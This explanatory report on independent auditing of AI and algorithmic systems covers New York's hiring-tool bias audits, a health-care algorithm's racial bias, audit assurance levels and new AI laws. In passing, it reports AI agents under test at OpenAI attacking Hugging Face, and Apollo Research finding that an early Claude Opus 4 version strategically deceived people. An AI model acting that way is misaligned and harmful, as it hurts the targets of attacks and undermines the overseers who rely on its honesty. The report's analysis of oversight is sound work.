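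Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says that among organisations that evaluate the most advanced AI models, only METR comes close to being able to do the whole job. With so few candidates, a company could usually guess which one a regulator would draw at random.

Hiring software is a closer match to the Gujarat case, because thousands of employers use similar tools and the market of auditors is growing. New York City has required audits of these tools since 2023, but it does not assign the auditors, fix their fees or repeat their measurements, as the Gujarat scheme did.

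### New York City's Local Law 144

The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. "Independent" means that the auditor has no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

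The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. (If the tool gives scores, she calculates the share of each group that scores above the median.) She then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, under a rule of thumb from the 1978 guidelines that the EEOC has decided to withdraw. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so an audit of Workday's screener under this law could omit two of the three kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley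 alleges.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. It is unclear how many of the remaining employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for instance by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether they do, so two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one.

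An employer with a bad audit also has a reason not to publish it, since a rejected applicant's lawyer might use it. By the study's estimate, the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with worse results had not published them.

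In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Most of the reported ratios passed the 0.8 test, but many audits left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown, which can hide a large difference. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool advanced only 30 of them, the true ratio would be 0.7. This case is extreme, but readers of the audit couldn't rule it out.

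The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one.

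That second review resembles Gujarat's repeat readings, except that it checked the regulator rather than the auditors. It also suggests that much of the problem was a lack of effort or skill, which more independence would not fix. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

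### Audits that reassure too much

When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets wrote that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't racist or sexist. Gerchick and colleagues quote such coverage as an example of people overestimating these audits. An applicant who reads "independently audited" on a careers page could easily make the same mistake.

Critics call this "audit-washing". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term for inadequate audits that let a company take credit for good conduct and may excuse the harm they were supposed to prevent. One of its examples is the outside assessment of a company's privacy programme that the Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a case. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.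 Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so a company with modest goals can easily pass.

Auditors can still harshly criticise the company that pays them. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors described some of its decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". They judged Facebook independently, but it did not have to follow their advice, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they wanted.

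The charge that audits give false reassurance is strongest when a company advertises the verdict and hides the details. It is a weaker argument for having no audits at all. Gerchick and colleagues could point out the missing applicants only because the law had led employers to publish their numbers. Without the law, critics would have had little to examine and applicants would have been no better protected. A weak audit probably does more good than harm if the auditor states plainly what they didn't check.

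### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, to examine part of the incident. Their 91-page report came out in August.

Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to an extract from the report on beSpacific (2026), a research blog. They talked to staff and received about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, explains the other terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agreement limited the investigators to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration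 in connection with the attack, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact material, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out.

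Their terms were considerably better than ORCAA's at HireVue, though OpenAI still chose them.

| Examiner | Who chose them | Who paid | Who set the scope | Who controlled the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA at HireVue | HireVue | HireVue | HireVue | HireVue handled publicity and restricted access |
| Auditor under Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | Mostly the city's rules | The employer posts a summary |
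| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Auditors under Gujarat's new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The state's rules | The auditor sent it to the regulator |

The investigators thanked OpenAI for the staff conversations and the data, and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent". That is a fair description of the access, since outsiders rarely see a model's raw reasoning after something has gone wrong, and no law required OpenAI to share it. The investigators were also open about the limits, so a careful reader would know which questions the report does not cover.

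Critics mostly fault OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post praised the investigators' work but argued that their access to future incidents depends entirely on the company's goodwill. The commenter argued that OpenAI gets the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one, and that it should allow the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Leicht objects to the six days and to a system in which investigators must afterwards explain what they weren't allowed to do.

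The critics are right about the scope. The agreement excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is one of the first things a regulator would want to know. The terms give much less reason to doubt what the investigators did report, because they had no fee to lose and they identified the redactions that mattered. The hope of being invited back might still have softened their tone or made them more willing to accept a narrow agreement, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

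### Three dismissals

An outside examiner often depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

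The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a sensible rule about confidential information and still enforce it most eagerly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what they had permission to share, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct in others.

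The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An OpenAI employee questioned by METR now has good reason to check with a lawyer before answering, or to say less. METR could keep its funding and staff and still learn less from its next six-day visit.

### Remedies and their costs

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund to remove the link between company and examiner. Each leading AI company would pay in perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the examiners, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference.

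A shared fund that chose and paid the assessors would stop companies from choosing and paying their own, much as a central pool did for environmental auditors in Gujarat. It wouldn't by itself give assessors access to what they need to examine. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund and an independent non-profit should run it. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its assessors could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would need a law. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because assessors often come from AI companies and may still own shares in them or hope to return.

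Assigning auditors means losing some expertise, because an auditor who is new to a company may spend weeks learning how its data fit together. Studies of mandatory auditor rotation in finance have found mixed results. For hiring tools the loss looks small, since impact ratios aren't very difficult to calculate. New York could assign auditors at random, set a realistic fee and have someone recalculate a sample of the results. A harder problem is that software vendors hold much of the data and the city has authority only over employers, so even a fully independent auditor might have to work with whatever the vendor chose to supply.

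Leicht proposes placing outside evaluators permanently inside the leading companies. They would read internal messages and logs, question executives and tell the government if something looked dangerous. He argues that many serious risks come from training decisions that companies make long before there is a product to test. He prefers outside organisations to government officials, partly because he thinks engineers would talk to them more freely and partly because he doesn't want the government stationed inside private companies.

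Evaluators who eat lunch with the engineers every day may come to see things their way, as the supplier auditors seem to have done. Leicht accepts this risk but expects it to matter less once the government requires the evaluations, because evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with their hosts to keep their access. He also suggests rotating them. But somebody would then have to oversee the evaluators, and he considers how to do so an open problem.

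OpenAI has begun to embed outside assessors on a limited basis, and signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he says the arrangement falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September, when Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Because OpenAI grants access voluntarily, it can also decide how much of that promise to keep.

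Examiners who don't ask for permission need another kind of protection. Raji, Xu and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed organisations that had scrutinised it. A legal safe harbour could protect researchers who follow set rules on consent and data security. Companies' privacy objections are sometimes valid, because a volunteer who donates her social media feed also hands over posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The rules would also have to define who counts as a researcher. The version of the EU's Digital Services Act that Raji, Xu and colleagues examined gave special access only to academics, which would have shut out journalists.

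Protecting outsiders from lawsuits would not protect an employee who talks to them. A company and its evaluators could agree in writing which staff may discuss which subjects, and name an outside arbiter for disputes. Under such an agreement, OpenAI and the three researchers might still have disagreed about what the researchers were allowed to tell METR, but the arbiter would have settled the dispute instead of OpenAI.

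## How the two methods are combined

When a developer restricts access to its system, an examiner can sometimes get access through one of its customers. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which examined a commercial algorithm that picks patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that American hospitals and insurers use such tools on roughly 200 million people a year.

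The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. The hospital's data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients included each patient's score and their later illnesses and costs. The researchers also knew which inputs the algorithm used and what its developer had trained it to predict. They had no contact with the developer until they had finished.

The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same help.

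The algorithm was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. American health care spends about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because some patients can't get to a clinic or take time off work, and some distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though race was not one of the inputs.

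To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't available when an algorithm makes its predictions. When the researchers trained new algorithms, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illness. A hospital that changed the target from cost to chronic illness could probably expect an improvement closer to this second one.

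### What either source alone would have missed

The problem with the algorithm appears only when its selections are compared with medical records. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the hospital's data and 17.7% of those selected, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. If someone had checked only the selections, using the impact ratio from New York's hiring law, the algorithm would have seemed to favour Black patients. The medical records show that Black patients made up an even larger share of those who needed the help.

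Even with the medical records, an examiner who didn't know the training target could only have guessed at the cause of the bias. She might have blamed a shortage of Black patients in the training data and asked the developer to collect more. The added data would have made the system better at predicting cost but left much the same bias.

Most of the file would have reassured a design reviewer, though the word "cost" in the specification might have made her suspicious. Race wasn't an input, and the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Cost was also a defensible target, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare ten leading algorithms, including this one. Black patients at this hospital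 cost more on average than White patients because they were sicker, so a reviewer could reasonably have guessed that predicting cost would work in their favour.

Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

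Both kinds of evidence together made the repair fairly obvious. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked unpaid with the developer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to use a version of this target in a later product. The reduction was measured in data, not in hospitals using the new version.

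### A working sequence

The study suggests an order of work for other systems:

1. The examiner reads the documents and lists what might go wrong, starting with any difference between the system's purpose and its training target.
2. She tests the running system for those faults, and checks whatever the documents claim about its behaviour.
3. If a result contradicts the documents, she goes back to the records and the staff to find out why.
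4. The developer adds each confirmed fault to the tests it runs before every release.

Suppose a vendor promises in its brochure that its hiring screener finds people who will do a job well. According to the specification, the vendor trained the screener to predict which applicants recruiters had invited to interview. The screener may therefore have learned the recruiters' preferences, including any bias against older people. The vendor says the screener ignores age because its engineers removed dates of birth and graduation years. The model card gives error rates by sex and race but not by age.

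The examiner now has a good reason to start with age. She submits each of 400 CVs in two versions, one implying that the applicant is 35 and the other 58. The screener advances 160 of the younger versions and 124 of the older ones. In 52 pairs it advances only the younger applicant, and in 16 only the older. If age made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

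This contradicts the vendor's claim, so she asks for the change log. Eight months after the vendor removed graduation years, an engineer added "time since last qualification", with a note that it improved accuracy, which here meant accuracy at predicting what recruiters would do. She asks the vendor to remove the field and run the pairs again, and the gap shrinks from 36 applicants to 10. The remaining gap probably comes from the training target. The vendor could train on supervisors' ratings instead, but these ratings exist only for people who got the job, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that they carry biases of their own.

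Finally, the vendor adds the paired CVs to its release tests and writes down the largest gap it will accept. The examiner withholds some unused pairs in case the vendor tunes the model to the rest. An employer would still have to check whether older applicants now get more interviews.

Reading the documents first, however, can lead an examiner to see the product as its makers do. If the documents never mention disability, they won't prompt anyone to test how the system treats disabled applicants. It seems wise to write some of the tests before reading the documents, preferably with people who have applied for jobs through such a system.

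*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar combination into a full procedure. Assessors interview people ranging from an organisation's leaders to those its system affects. They also examine the data, models and results, and grade both the process and its outcomes against a list of good practices. The researchers tried the procedure on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts about it, and found early signs that it was usable and picked up problems specific to each system.

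They didn't compare it with a review of only process or only outcomes, though. They also assume that a better process leads to a better system, without trying to prove it. The case for combining the methods still depends more on examples such as the health-care algorithm than on controlled comparisons.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditors could check. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels to grade that trust. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

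| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can check | Example of a conclusion | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs, a few internal documents, key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
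| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Faults in areas she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
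| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise inspections | The company has kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything she can't see in the outputs. At level 2, she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself and confirms that the version she tested is the one customers use. The working sequence needs something close to level 2, because the auditor has to go back to the records when a test gives an unexpected result. For the hiring screener, a level 1 auditor could report that she found no sign of age bias in three weeks, and a level 2 auditor could add that she repeated the vendor's age test and got the same result.

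Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

A single grade can't capture everything about an audit. The METR and Redwood investigators had deep access at OpenAI, but only to material about the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A whole level 1 audit might cost that much, so an investigator without the company's help might have had to read far less.

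The levels also measure only confidence in the answer, not whether the auditor asked the right question. An auditor could have established with very high assurance that the health-care algorithm predicted costs accurately for both races, without asking whether cost was a good measure of medical need.

### Two assessments of one model

Companies that build frontier models sometimes publish outsiders' findings alongside their own in a system card, a report that accompanies a model's release. The May 2025 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 describes testing by Apollo Research, which found that an early version strategically deceived people often enough that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic's own assessment, by contrast, found no significant signs of systematic deception or hidden goals, and the company released the model.

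Anthropic wrote that it had seen behaviour similar to what Apollo found in early versions of the model, which were far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal at all costs, so they were well suited to exposing this problem. Anthropic traced part of the excessive obedience to a set of training examples it had accidentally left out, which Apollo could not have learned from the model's answers alone.

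Apollo and Anthropic tested different versions of the model, and readers have only Anthropic's word that the fault was fixed. The company said that in its own similar tests, the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use, though it still found the behaviour somewhat concerning. Anthropic may well have been right, but repeating Apollo's tests on the final version would have given much better evidence. The card would then have documented the whole process, from an outsider finding the problem, to tracing its cause in the records, to an outsider checking the fix.

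### What the law requires

Legislators have combined internal and external work in several ways, and most of the schemes have barely started.

| Scheme | What the company does | What outsiders do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | Checks its own system and documents, then declares that they comply | Nothing before the product goes on sale | Start put back to December 2027 for hiring tools |
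| EU AI Act, notified body | Supplies technical documents and test results | Examine them, and run tests if these are unconvincing | Start put back to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assesses its platform's risks every year | Audit the platform every year | In force, with public audits since 2024 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publishes a safety framework and updates it annually | Audit the developer every year | Signed in July 2026 |
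| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on other laws | Seek certification or join a state register | Signed in September 2026, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Submits its most powerful models to oversight | Licensed organisations monitor them | Discussion draft |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk but lets its developer use internal control. The developer checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the product on the market. Notified bodies, the Act's outside assessors, mostly assess AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. They also assess biometric systems whose developers haven't fully applied EU technical standards.

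A notified body works in roughly the order described above. It reads the documents and, if it finds the developer's tests unconvincing, runs its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. The vendor of the age-biased screener would face none of this before selling it. Legislators restricted outside assessment partly because existing certifiers had little experience with risks other than product safety. That was a fair reason to start slowly, but the restriction leaves some of the systems most likely to discriminate with the weakest check. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, so there are no results yet to compare.

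For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can demand documents and then test the model if the documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts to help, and Stan notes that Europe appointed 60 in June 2026.

Every year, the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose, including risks from their recommendation algorithms. They then pay an independent auditor to check whether they have met their obligations, and publish both reports. A coalition of civil society groups read the first risk assessments in 2025 and complained that the assessments focused on what users posted and gave too little attention to the design of the platforms.

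In February 2026 the Commission likewise said in a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay might harm users, including children. TikTok rejected this. The company had by then published two rounds of assessments and audits, so the yearly cycle had not settled the question, but it gave the Commission and the campaigners something specific to criticise, which few outsiders had before.

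#### The United States

American proposals mostly centre on "independent verification organisations". The government would set safety standards and license private bodies to check whether AI systems meet them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the idea favourably, but Fathom has spent two years developing it.

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that requires yearly audits of large language models. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the law also sets rules on what auditors may see and what companies must publish. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, and Fathom reports that Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot.

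California's two laws mainly govern who may do the work. According to Stan, the state must certify verification organisations by January 2028 and set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled.

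A federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would license verification organisations nationally. It would also block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading companies, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. By September Congress had stalled on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

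The proposals differ most over what happens when a verifier finds something dangerous. Under the federal draft, the verifier would tell state and federal attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Fathom reports that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a release, whereas OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. Under OpenAI's proposal, auditors would remain dependent on the companies they examine.

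Illinois's law and the federal draft also focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. A verifier could assess those risks perfectly without examining flattery, medical bias or the treatment of older applicants. Fathom would have voluntary schemes cover most harms to individuals, with easier access to insurance as one incentive to join. That might attract careful companies, but a vendor that suspects its screener is biased has a strong reason not to join.

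### Whether combined schemes become paperwork

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen if auditors rely on documents, which are easier to check than behaviour, because a company soon learns which ones its auditor reads. California's laws cover assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could assess these thoroughly without querying the model. In Illinois, an auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework would repeat the weakness of Google's privacy assessments.

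In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that a certificate can go out of date as soon as the model changes. They were discussing a proposal for an industry-funded standards body, which they feared could become an "industry stamp". They propose that the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. This addresses changes to the model, but it could make the problem of paperwork worse, because companies are good at documenting processes. Much depends on whether the monitoring uses results from the live product. Their proposal to tie company funding to guaranteed model access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either, seems more clearly useful.

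Defenders of outside checks can reply that records are often needed to understand a test result. For example, one line in a specification explained the health-care algorithm's bias. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that an independent check comes too late unless the company kept records at the time.

Fathom answers the objection differently. It insists that verifiers test the model with their own tools and methods, as in a crash test. Auditors would then have to do more than read files, but such testing can't reveal that a developer chose the wrong training target.

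The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is nearly true of tests before release, but it overstates the case overall, because researchers have learned a lot by testing products without permission.

The objection is a good reason to be strict about what counts as a combined examination. A reader of an audit report could look for at least one test that the company didn't choose and at least one internal record that the auditor requested because of a test result. The study of the health-care algorithm had the equivalent of both, but New York's hiring law doesn't require either in a bias audit.

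### Audits by the people affected

An examiner can follow every step of the working sequence and still accept a purpose that the people affected by the system would dispute. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, asked 16 queer people at a machine-learning conference to look for harms in four cases: a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers, a free chatbot funded by personalised advertising, software that removes sexually explicit images, and the labelling of hateful posts to train such software. Each group of four spent half an hour on one case, using a worksheet that ran from the definition of the problem to the system's evaluation.

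All four groups traced harms to the stages before training, when the problem is defined and the data is collected. For the image filter, they asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. If the people who label the training images find a drag performance more obscene than a similar straight one, the filter will learn to remove it. A tester who measured the filter against those labels would record each removal as correct. The problem with the advertising chatbot was the business itself, which made money from what people confided about their relationships and mental health.

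Participants who discussed the therapy chatbot thought it might do more good than harm for a teenager in a hostile home who had no safe way to see a therapist. Testing the chatbot's answers couldn't show whether this was true, because that depends on what other help the teenager could get.

Pranav and colleagues are careful about how much they claim. The workshop participants all had technical backgrounds, came from a single conference, and examined descriptions of systems rather than real products. The worksheet asked every group about problem definition, which may partly explain why every group found harms there. Nobody carried out a conventional audit of the same systems, so the workshop can't show that such an audit would have missed these harms.

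The experience of people affected by a system is a useful source of questions. The developer of one health-care algorithm had defined "need" as future cost, and an ordinary accuracy test couldn't expose the mistake because it used the same definition. A patient who had put off seeing a doctor because she couldn't get time off work might have spotted the flaw as soon as someone told her what the algorithm predicted.
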